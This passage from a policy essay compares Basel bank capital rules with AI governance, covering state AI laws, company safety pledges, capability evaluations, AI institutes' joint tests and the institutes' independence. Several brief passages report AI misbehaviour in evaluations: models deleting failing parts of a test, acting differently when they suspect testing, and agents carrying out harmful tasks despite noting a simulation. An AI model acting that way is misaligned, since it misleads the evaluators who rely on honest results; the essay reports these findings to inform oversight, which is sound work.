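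Senate Bill 53 still has gaps. It did not cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called that a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California has since adopted further laws that set standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state applies Senate Bill 53 could matter well beyond California.

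In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims and was due to take effect at the start of 2027. The act places a new oversight office for AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models. The three state laws deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

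Like transposition in finance, these laws make voluntary text binding, but the text has a different origin. In banking, public officials agree on a number and national law applies it to every bank. AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks themselves, governments then asked more companies to write them, and now the law makes some of those documents compulsory. Senate Bill 53 requires each company to choose its own thresholds and follow what it has written, but sets no maximum level of danger. Two companies could therefore set very different limits and both comply. A company with a strict framework also takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, which may tempt lawyers to remove the clearest promises.

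### Arguments over company pledges

The best argument for company pledges is that they reach the people who know most about the models. A developer sees what a model can do months before the public does, and it controls training and internal use. A government with no legal power over those activities can only ask the developer to act voluntarily. Pledges can also cover companies in many countries quickly. The Seoul commitments brought in companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia on a single day, long before any shared law could have covered them.

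Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and can outlast a change of government. The White House commitments survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, though perhaps there was little to repeal because nobody was enforcing them. The safety frameworks are better evidence for the value of experimentation, because legislators in Brussels and Sacramento could draw on documents that companies had already tried writing and using.

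Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, took roughly this view when the Seoul commitments came out. He called them an important step but said they would "have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Critics worry that the regulation will not follow the pledges. A company gets good publicity on the day it signs, but the burden of compliance comes later and the company can often avoid it. For this reason, the Midas Project argued that governments and civil society should stop companies from benefiting from promises they do not keep. Public ratings of companies can help, but they depend heavily on what the companies disclose. A pledge may also make new rules seem less urgent, although California's rapid move from frameworks to legislation is evidence against this.

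Pledges are also weak because companies choose whether to take part. Google and Meta could stay out of the Paris Declaration, while a bank cannot stay out of its home country's capital rules. The companies that sign may be those with the least to change, a possibility the White House scores tentatively support. A pledge is most useful where no law applies, but there compliance depends only on the company's goodwill. At home, the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments were beyond the reach of any Western supervisor, and none had published a framework by the end of 2025.

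## Measuring compliance: bank capital ratios and AI evaluations

Even trained scorers found it hard to agree on whether AI companies had kept their White House commitments, because the wording was vague. Bank supervisors disagree too, but they share a formula for capital ratios and a minimum. A reviewer from Singapore can read Canada's rules and see whether the minimum is 4.5% or 4%, and an investor who knows no Canadian law can compare the ratios of a bank in Toronto and one in Madrid. AI governance has no equivalent number, and it is not obvious what should be measured.

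### How the capital ratio works

The formula is short:

*capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)*

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets minimum capital as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Common equity must be at least 4.5%, Tier 1 capital at least 6%, and total capital at least 8%. Tier 1 capital consists of common equity and some other instruments that absorb losses while the bank is still in business. The standard also requires a buffer of common equity worth another 2.5%, and a bank that uses its buffer faces limits on its dividends. Some banks, including systemically important ones, face further requirements.

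Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4, all of it common equity. The weights in this example are illustrative.

| Asset | Amount | Standard weight | Weighted amount | Weight with the bank's own model | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 30 | 35% | 10.5 | 35% | 10.5 |
| Company loans | 30 | 100% | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Total | 100 | | 40.5 | | 28.5 |
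| Capital ratio | | | 9.9% | | 14.0% |

With the standard weights, the ratio is 4 ÷ 40.5, or 9.9%, which is above the 8% minimum but below the 10.5% the bank needs once the buffer is included. The Basel rules let a bank use its own statistical models for some assets if its supervisor approves. If this bank's model cuts the weight of company loans to 60%, its ratio rises to 14.0%, above the 10.5% it needs, but the bank is no safer because its loans and capital haven't changed.

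The output floor in the 2017 part of Basel III limits this effect. A bank's risk-weighted assets can be no lower than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method, even if its own models produce less. Here 72.5% of 40.5 is 29.4, so the ratio falls from 14.0% to 13.6%. The change is small because the floor still lets a bank cut its standard figure by more than a quarter. The floor has a larger effect on banks whose models produce figures much further below the standard one. In the Basel Committee's illustration, a bank's models produce risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method produces 140, so the floor raises the bank's figure by a third, to 101.5. Under the Committee's *Transitional arrangements*, the floor started at 50% in 2023 and rises in steps.

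### How far banks' models disagree

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how the models of 32 large international banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how likely each was to default and how much the lender would then lose. These differences could move an outlier's reported capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

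A difference of two percentage points is large. A bank with capital of 10 reports a ratio of 12% if its model estimates risk-weighted assets of 83, and 8% if the estimate is 125. The most cautious outlier would therefore count about 50% more risk than the most optimistic one, and its ratio would be exactly at the minimum while the other's was comfortably above it. The banks disagreed most about lending to governments, possibly because governments seldom default, which leaves little data for estimating the risk.

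In a separate test of trading positions that year, fifteen banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation in their results to the multipliers that supervisors apply to banks' own figures. These multipliers usually raise the capital requirement, and supervisors typically do not disclose them. The Committee also found banks' public reports too poor for investors to tell how much of the difference between banks reflected real risk.

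Neither test proves that banks were cheating. Most of the variation in banks' average credit-risk weights came from differences in what they owned, which the ratio is supposed to reflect. But a bank with lower risk-weighted assets needs less capital, so it has a reason to prefer the more lenient of two defensible models. The capital side of the ratio can also be manipulated. In the 1990s, the Japanese authorities let banks count doubtful tax assets as capital.

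Regulators have therefore had to keep fixing the measure. Besides the output floor, they added a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights. It would be 4% for the bank in the example. A bank cannot improve its leverage ratio by changing its risk model, but the ratio treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. In the United States, banks increasingly need more capital to meet leverage requirements than to meet risk-weighted ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and some critics object that capital then no longer matches risk. Since 2025, American regulators have adopted or proposed changes to both kinds of requirement, including a new proposal to implement the last part of Basel III. Together, the changes would reduce the capital banks must hold.

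### Possible equivalents for AI

To do the same job as a bank capital ratio, an AI measure would have to rise and fall with the danger a model poses, and outsiders would have to be able to recalculate it. Four candidates are already used for other purposes, but each fails at least one of these requirements.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators like it because it gives them a clear threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (word fragments) it trained on, and then by six, gives an estimate of the figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about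 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Many developers no longer publish these details, so a regulator would need the power to demand them.

Compute also measures effort rather than ability. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page in the research group's model database, records that the model ranked second of 67 when Meta released it in July 2024. It has since dropped to a shared 169th place out of 248, although its training compute has not changed. Developers can also make a model more capable after training, for example by giving it better tools or more time on each problem, which does not count towards the threshold. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it would be a poor test of whether a developer has made a model safe.

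**Dangerous-capability tests** measure more directly whether a model could cause harm. Evaluators ask a model to do things such as break into a computer system or answer questions that would help someone make a biological weapon, and record how often it succeeds. AI institutes and specialist firms can run these tests on any openly released model, but they need the developer's permission to test others. Once the best models all score near the top of a test, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. Three former officials and policy researchers concluded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They cited saturation, results published without their uncertainty, and the weakness of certifying a system on one date when it may later change.

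**Time horizons** express a model's ability as a length of time. METR, which counted the companies' safety frameworks, records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. The result is easy to understand and has no fixed ceiling, unlike a percentage score, which matters because the horizon has been doubling within months. But evaluators need ever longer tasks to measure it, and paying experts to do those tasks is slow and expensive. Outsiders can repeat the measurement only if they have the tasks, and publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate, and is several times shorter at 80% than at 50%. Because most of the tasks involve software, a long horizon might mean that a model would be dangerous if misused, or only that it is good at programming.

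**Safety-framework thresholds** are the limits companies set for themselves under the Seoul commitments and the laws that followed. Their purpose is the closest to that of the Basel minimum, because crossing one is supposed to trigger a response. Most describe an ability in words, such as giving substantial help to a novice who wants to build a weapon, and the company decides whether its model has that ability. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says the right mix of outside assessment depends partly on how close a model is to the thresholds. A developer following this advice would have to judge how close its model is before deciding how much outside checking that judgement needs.

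### The network's joint tests

Of these candidates, dangerous-capability tests are the closest to the work of the AI institutes, which have tried measuring the same models together. Like the Basel Committee's test portfolios, these joint exercises are partly meant to find out why different teams get different answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identified three published exercises in a November 2026 review of the network's work.

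| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two models as agents for fraud and leaks; two for cybersecurity; names withheld |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards; hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
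| Languages | 14, in the general-knowledge test | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leaks strand |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same school mathematics problems. Singapore initially measured a score of 89.9%, and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on the model's output length and to how software extracted its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

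A larger gap on the reading test came from differences in how the teams prompted the model. The British institute used basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent more time refining its instructions, and got 82.7. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) treated these as legitimate differences in how hard each team had tried to get the best out of the model. But if this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded the limit only in the American team's test.

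The second exercise showed how much the results depend on who grades them. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A third AI model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. They disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For example, when asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model mentioned the legal and ethical issues but also explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted the answer, but the human grader did not.

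Some evaluation questions also had different right answers in different countries, whereas a 4.5% capital ratio means the same thing in every Basel jurisdiction. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

This exercise also included a cybersecurity part with more than 130,000 prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on the instructions beforehand, which the three institutes had not done in the first exercise, saved time and made the evaluations more robust. It also warns against treating any of the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release.

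Grading became harder in the third exercise, which tested agents. In the fraud and leaks strand, each agent used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each language. One agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that the better of two automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the worse one on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient.

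The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often received safe results because they could not operate the tools needed to finish harmful tasks. A regulator who relied on the score alone would have rewarded the agents for this inability. The team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

The cybersecurity strand was more encouraging about small differences in method. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran it, and Seah and colleagues name the others as the United Kingdom and Australia. They varied the instructions, the tools and the budget of tokens, and most of these changes had little effect on success rates. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gained almost nothing. One exception was temperature, a setting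 that controls how random a model's output is. On one set of hacking tasks, the average score of a model labelled E fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other model, F, was much less sensitive. (The closing summary of the findings has the two models the wrong way round.)

The choice of test mattered far more. Model E solved 67.5% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and 10.5% in another. Faults in the test environment also affected the results. The evaluators found signs of them, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, a wrong file name in the instructions directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A standard that capped a model's "hacking ability" would therefore have to specify the benchmark, the settings and the state of the test machine, much as the Basel text specifies what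 counts as capital.

To use the results as a check on other members, an institute would also have to be able to repeat the tests. The leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada doing so in any. The United States helped lead the first exercise and did not take part in the third.

### What the institutes agree on

The network has since turned some of this experience into shared principles. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed. Evaluators should:

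- state what a test is for before running it
- make the method transparent and repeatable
- decide whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each test separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- give the uncertainty of results and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

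All of this is sensible, and none of it says what result would be unacceptable. The same page listed five open questions:

- Does a test need a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and staff are short?
- How much should they publish, given that some details could help people misuse a model?
- How flexible should a common template for reports be?
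- How should they test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it?

By July 2026, members had published papers on three of them, according to AISI. The French institute advised evaluators to start with the decision a test is meant to inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. The Canadian institute favoured openness except about sensitive material, such as data on weapons or methods for bypassing safeguards. Singapore's paper on testing whole systems recommended realistic environments and a mix of automated and human marking.

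The question about risk models matters most for compliance. A bank's capital ratio is linked fairly directly to harm, since losses reduce capital and a bank with no capital left is insolvent. But nobody can yet say how much more likely a serious attack becomes when an AI model's score on a hacking test rises from 40% to 60%. Banks struggled to agree on the risk of lending to governments because they had few defaults to learn from, and evaluators have even less evidence for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

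The first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not address the problem. It excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much more a person can do with a model's help than with, say, an internet search. These tests are among those a regulator would most want when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

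The guidance covers several ways a score can mislead. A company hosting a model may run a compressed version that performs worse than the original. A model may find the answers online, or delete the part of a test that it is failing. It may also behave differently when something in the task suggests a test. In the third joint exercise, a few agents wrote that they seemed to be in a simulation, and some carried out the harmful task anyway. Evaluators can count such statements, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and measuring undisclosed detection is still an unsolved research problem. Bank examiners face a different problem, because managers may hide bad loans but the loans do not change when examined.

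### Auditing procedures instead

Perhaps AI governance doesn't need a numerical measure of compliance. Many standards prescribe procedures, and auditors check whether people followed them. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force's standards mostly concern procedures, such as checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments, and reviewers from other countries grade each member on them. Even the Basel Committee's published grades are judgements about how closely a country's rules match its standards.

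The network's guidance gives an AI auditor many procedures to check. It advises evaluators to refine their instructions on one set of questions and keep another set, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final result. They should also keep full logs, record the model version and settings, and compare a sample of automated grades with human ones. An auditor who can see the records can answer yes or no to whether each procedure was followed. Some procedures already have legal weight. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and requires evidence that their results are valid, both within the test and outside it.

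Process standards also suit AI, where measures quickly become outdated. Unlike a fixed score on a current benchmark, a rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities before release, using methods that outsiders can repeat, would still make sense after models saturate that benchmark.

A developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. An audit can establish that the company tested the model properly and reported the result honestly, but someone still has to decide what result is too dangerous, and California's law leaves that decision to the company. Procedures are also hard to judge from outside, which makes mock compliance easier. A company could produce extensive test records without letting the results affect any decision. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised to publish results in a standard format, but this would help readers compare them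 only if the companies had also run comparable tests.

Bank regulation needs both numerical limits and sound procedures. Japan in the 1990s had a capital requirement but lacked the honest supervision to back it up. AI governance is in the opposite position, with growing agreement on how to test but no agreed limit. Process standards are probably the more realistic basis for a common AI standard over the next few years, and a national authority with access to a developer's records could enforce them. But investors, foreign governments and the public would have much less information than a bank's capital ratio gives them, so any pressure for compliance would depend heavily on the auditors' skill and independence.

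## The expertise and independence of central banks and AI institutes

Anyone who audits AI developers will need technical skill and some protection from both the developers and the government in power. Central banks have a fair amount of both, which many scholars think helps explain why the Basel standards worked. They argue that officials who have similar training and stay in their posts for years reach international agreements more easily and can then implement them at home. AI institutes also employ specialists, but most institutes have little such protection.

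### Expert communities and regulator networks

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of this idea in 1992. He described an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. When a problem is new and technical, governments are unsure where their interests lie, so they ask experts. If the experts in different countries belong to the same community, the governments get similar advice. Some of the experts then take government posts, and the policy can outlast the ministers who first asked for advice. In an earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that Algeria and Egypt became more supportive of a joint clean-up plan as marine scientists gained influence in their governments.

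Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, focused more on officials' jobs than on their beliefs. In *A New World Order* (2004), she described how regulators, judges and legislators deal with their foreign counterparts without going through foreign ministries. Some of these networks exchange information, some help members enforce their own laws, and some harmonise rules. These networks help with compliance because the official who agrees to a rule abroad is often the one who will write or apply it at home.

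Experts may also bring countries' rules closer together without intending to. *Understanding the epistemic sources of regulatory convergence* (2026), a conference paper on German financial policy since the 2007–2008 crisis, argues that central banks that rely heavily on science can become "unwitting agents of convergence" because of how scientific knowledge builds up.

Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, objected to the epistemic account of Basel I in the same journal issue in which Haas set out his theory. When many developing countries struggled to repay their debts in the early 1980s, central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe. They did not at first agree on how to respond, so they lacked the shared policy that Haas's definition requires. Kapstein attributed the 1988 accord to the power and common purpose of the United States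 and Britain. The two countries had agreed on bank capital standards between themselves in early 1987, and the other members knew they might apply those standards to foreign banks in New York and London.

Expertise still mattered in this account. Experts had to work out the risk weights, and the shared fear of a bank run made it easier to argue that the Anglo-American proposal was more than an attempt to handicap Japanese banks. But it took two powerful governments to turn a shared view of the problem into a common rule.

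### What central bankers brought

Most large central banks now have legal independence, and their senior officials serve fixed terms. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and by law a president can dismiss them only for cause. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. A treaty forbids members of the European Central Bank's governing bodies from taking instructions from governments. Both institutions also supervise banks and can demand records, send in examiners and order a bank to change its practices.

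Officials at independent central banks can make commitments that extend beyond the next election. But legal independence was much rarer in 1988, when the Basel Committee agreed its first capital standard. The Bank of England, the Bank of France and the Bank of Japan were still subordinate to their governments and became independent only in the 1990s. Some members, such as the People's Bank of China, are not independent today. Independence also doesn't guarantee that a central bank will implement standards on time, since the Federal Reserve was late with both Basel II and the last part of Basel III.

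In 1988 most members of the Basel Committee had lasting mandates and authority over banks. The Bank of England, for example, had supervised banks under an act of Parliament since 1979, and nobody expected the next government to change its purpose. A lasting mandate and this authority probably mattered more for compliance with Basel I than formal independence did.

An AI institute might not yet be a good candidate for full independence. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) reviews Paul Tucker's book of the same name, which asks when elected politicians should hand power to agencies insulated from politics. Tucker, who spent 30 years at the Bank of England, sets conditions that include a goal politicians can state clearly, fairly settled public preferences about it, and good reason to expect that the agency's tools will work. Low inflation comes close to meeting these conditions,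 but safe AI does not, because there is no agreed measure of a dangerous model and governments have changed their minds about how to weigh safety against speed.

### The main institutes compared

No AI institute combines its own income, long fixed terms and supervisory powers as a central bank does. The institutes' resources also differ widely. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year government loan, for a total of about $15 million, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

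| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute of its own | Roughly $80–90 million a year; over three times the American centre's staff |
| US centre (CAISI until 2026) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | No statute of its own | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan |
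| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of January 2024, and the AI Act | Paid from the Commission's budget; about 125 staff in 2025 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | No statute of its own | About 30 staff in 2025 |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | A public electronics research institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned at launch |
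| Singapore AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | No statute of its own | S$50 million for the research centre from 2022 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | ISED, the industry department | No statute of its own | C$50 million over five years |

Their powers over developers differ less, because only the European body has any of substance.

| Body | Powers over developers | Access to models | Later changes |
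|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Voluntary agreements | "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025; interim director since that September |
| US | None | Voluntary agreements | Two changes of name; one director removed and another resigned in 2026 |
| EU | The Commission can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines | By law if necessary | Enforcement powers due from August 2026 |
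| Japan | None | Voluntary | Kept under three prime ministers |
| South Korea | None | Voluntary | Kept after the impeachment of the president whose government founded it |
| Singapore | None | Voluntary | Grew out of an existing centre in 2024 |
| Canada | None | Voluntary | Kept under a new prime minister in 2025 |

The EU AI Office most resembles a bank supervisor. It is not independent, because it is a department of the Commission, whose members are politicians. But its duties are harder to change than its management, because a new Commission could not repeal the AI Act without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

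The British institute has no statutory basis, but it survived the change of governing party in 2024. The new Labour government later narrowed its mandate to security risks, such as cyberattacks and AI help with weapons, and dropped bias from it. According to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. These ties give its findings a route into policy, but they depend on who holds office.

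### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

A government can quickly redirect an institute without closing it, as happened in the United States. According to MeriTalk, the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. It placed the institute in NIST, a federal agency for measurement science. Congress never formally authorised the institute, according to FedScoop, so a later administration could change its name and job without new legislation.

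On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration announced the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," CIO Dive reported. The centre stayed in NIST and became the industry's main point of contact for government testing.

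Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and competition. Each was partly right. The centre kept testing frontier models, but a March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, and the security of American AI.

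CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would serve as acting director. He still held the post in November.

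The centre's work became less public over the same months. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). In August Congress began asking for an explanation.

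NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still publishes some work. It lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the first reports of the order. Perhaps the restriction applies mainly to American models. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring uplift, which the institute network's first guidance does not cover.

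The web page's title shows that CAISI had become CAISSI by early November, with a second S for "Super". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain prominence, and possibly money, from being closer to the president.

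The events of June 2026 are better evidence of the centre's influence than the titles. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had briefings on what it could do. But Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved in the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

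### What an institute's promise is worth

In November 2024 the American institute joined the others in promising to work towards common testing methods. Seven months later it had a new name and a new brief, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It might therefore have to oppose a common AI standard that foreign governments wrote into law.

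The United States has nevertheless remained in the network, hosted its meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and publicised the list of agreed practices that followed. This suggests that an institute can keep promises about its own work, such as recording logs or sharing methods, after a change of government, because doing so takes little effort and helps the staff do their jobs. However, the United States helped to lead the first joint test but did not take part in the third.

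A promise about what developers may do is worth much less. Suppose the institutes agreed that no company should release a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test. The American centre could measure the score but not stop the release, and the officials with the power to stop it would not have made the promise. The Federal Reserve can also fail to implement a Basel standard, but it has the authority to write one into its own rules.

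Congress could make the centre more permanent. The version of the AI Security and Innovation Act that the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June would establish it in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee approved the bill on 25 June, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for three years. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary would appoint the director under this draft.

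A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself make it independent. If the commerce secretary appoints the director and Congress sets the budget each year, both branches would have plenty of influence over the centre. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department because Commerce also has a mission to promote economic growth.

The American institute is the least settled of the AI institutes. Britain, Canada and South Korea kept theirs when their leaders changed, and South Korea now has a law that provides for one. But the largest frontier developers are mostly American, so the American institute's promises would matter most.

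### How much the experts agree

An expert community can survive political upheaval if its members keep talking and moving between the same institutions. AI evaluators have some of the features Haas described in such communities. The strongest is their shared standards of evidence, since the institutes have already agreed on basic principles for running and reporting tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the network's members worked on these principles at technical workshops in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It said they also held exchanges there with researchers and companies.

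The International AI Safety Report is the best evidence of common ground on cause and effect. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The British institute provides the secretariat. Some 30 countries, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominated people to an advisory panel for the first edition. The countries included China, India and Brazil, none of which belongs to the institute network. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers made the final decisions on content.

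The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations. It could describe with some confidence the harms that have already occurred, such as scams and fake sexual images. The 2025 edition recorded disagreement among experts about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Some find it implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

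That is a wide range for a community's beliefs about cause and effect. The central bankers of the early 1980s lacked a policy but agreed on the danger, whereas AI experts have no common policy and still disagree about one of the largest dangers. The report has also lost some political backing, because the United States declined to support the 2026 edition.

The institutes agree more closely on a narrower set of risks. The American centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the British institute prioritises much the same list. If evaluators can build a common standard for any risks, it will probably be for these.

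### Skill inside companies

Central banks train and keep many of their own specialists, and most of the economics they use is published in journals. In AI, much of the newest knowledge stays inside the companies. A developer's staff know what data a model was trained on and which safety measures failed. They also see models that nobody outside the company has tested.

Institutes therefore recruit from the companies they assess. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and the centre reputedly has some of the best technical talent in Washington. People also move between regulators and industry in finance. In a study of these revolving doors in international standard-setting, Seabrooke and colleagues note that scholars assume the practice is rampant in financial regulation and have linked it to regulatory capture, in which regulators come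 to serve the industry they oversee. Recruiting from industry creates another problem in a small field where governments quarrel with particular developers. Burns's experience qualified him to run the American centre but seems to have counted against him.

An AI institute's knowledge also depends on its access to models. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, but outside the EU a developer can usually turn down a request to test an unreleased model, or give the testers only a few days. This gives an institute some reason to soften its criticism of a developer's current model, because it will want access to the next one.

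Voluntary access has still produced useful results. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American centre. So a well-funded body with no legal powers can find faults that developers then acknowledge. But the developers write these documents, and readers can't tell whether they left out other findings.

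### Arguments for bodies without powers

Some would say that the institutes' lack of regulatory power helps them cooperate. A technical body risks less by admitting that its first result was wrong, as Singapore's did in the first joint test, because no company's licence depends on the result. Developers may also speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. The Trump administration has stayed in a network devoted to measurement, but it would probably not have accepted a network of regulators.

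The Basel Committee's history gives this argument some support. The committee spent its first years mainly exchanging information and deciding which country should supervise which part of an international bank, and it agreed a common capital standard only 14 years after its founding. The AI network could similarly move from shared methods to shared limits, which in Slaughter's terms would turn an information network into a harmonisation network.

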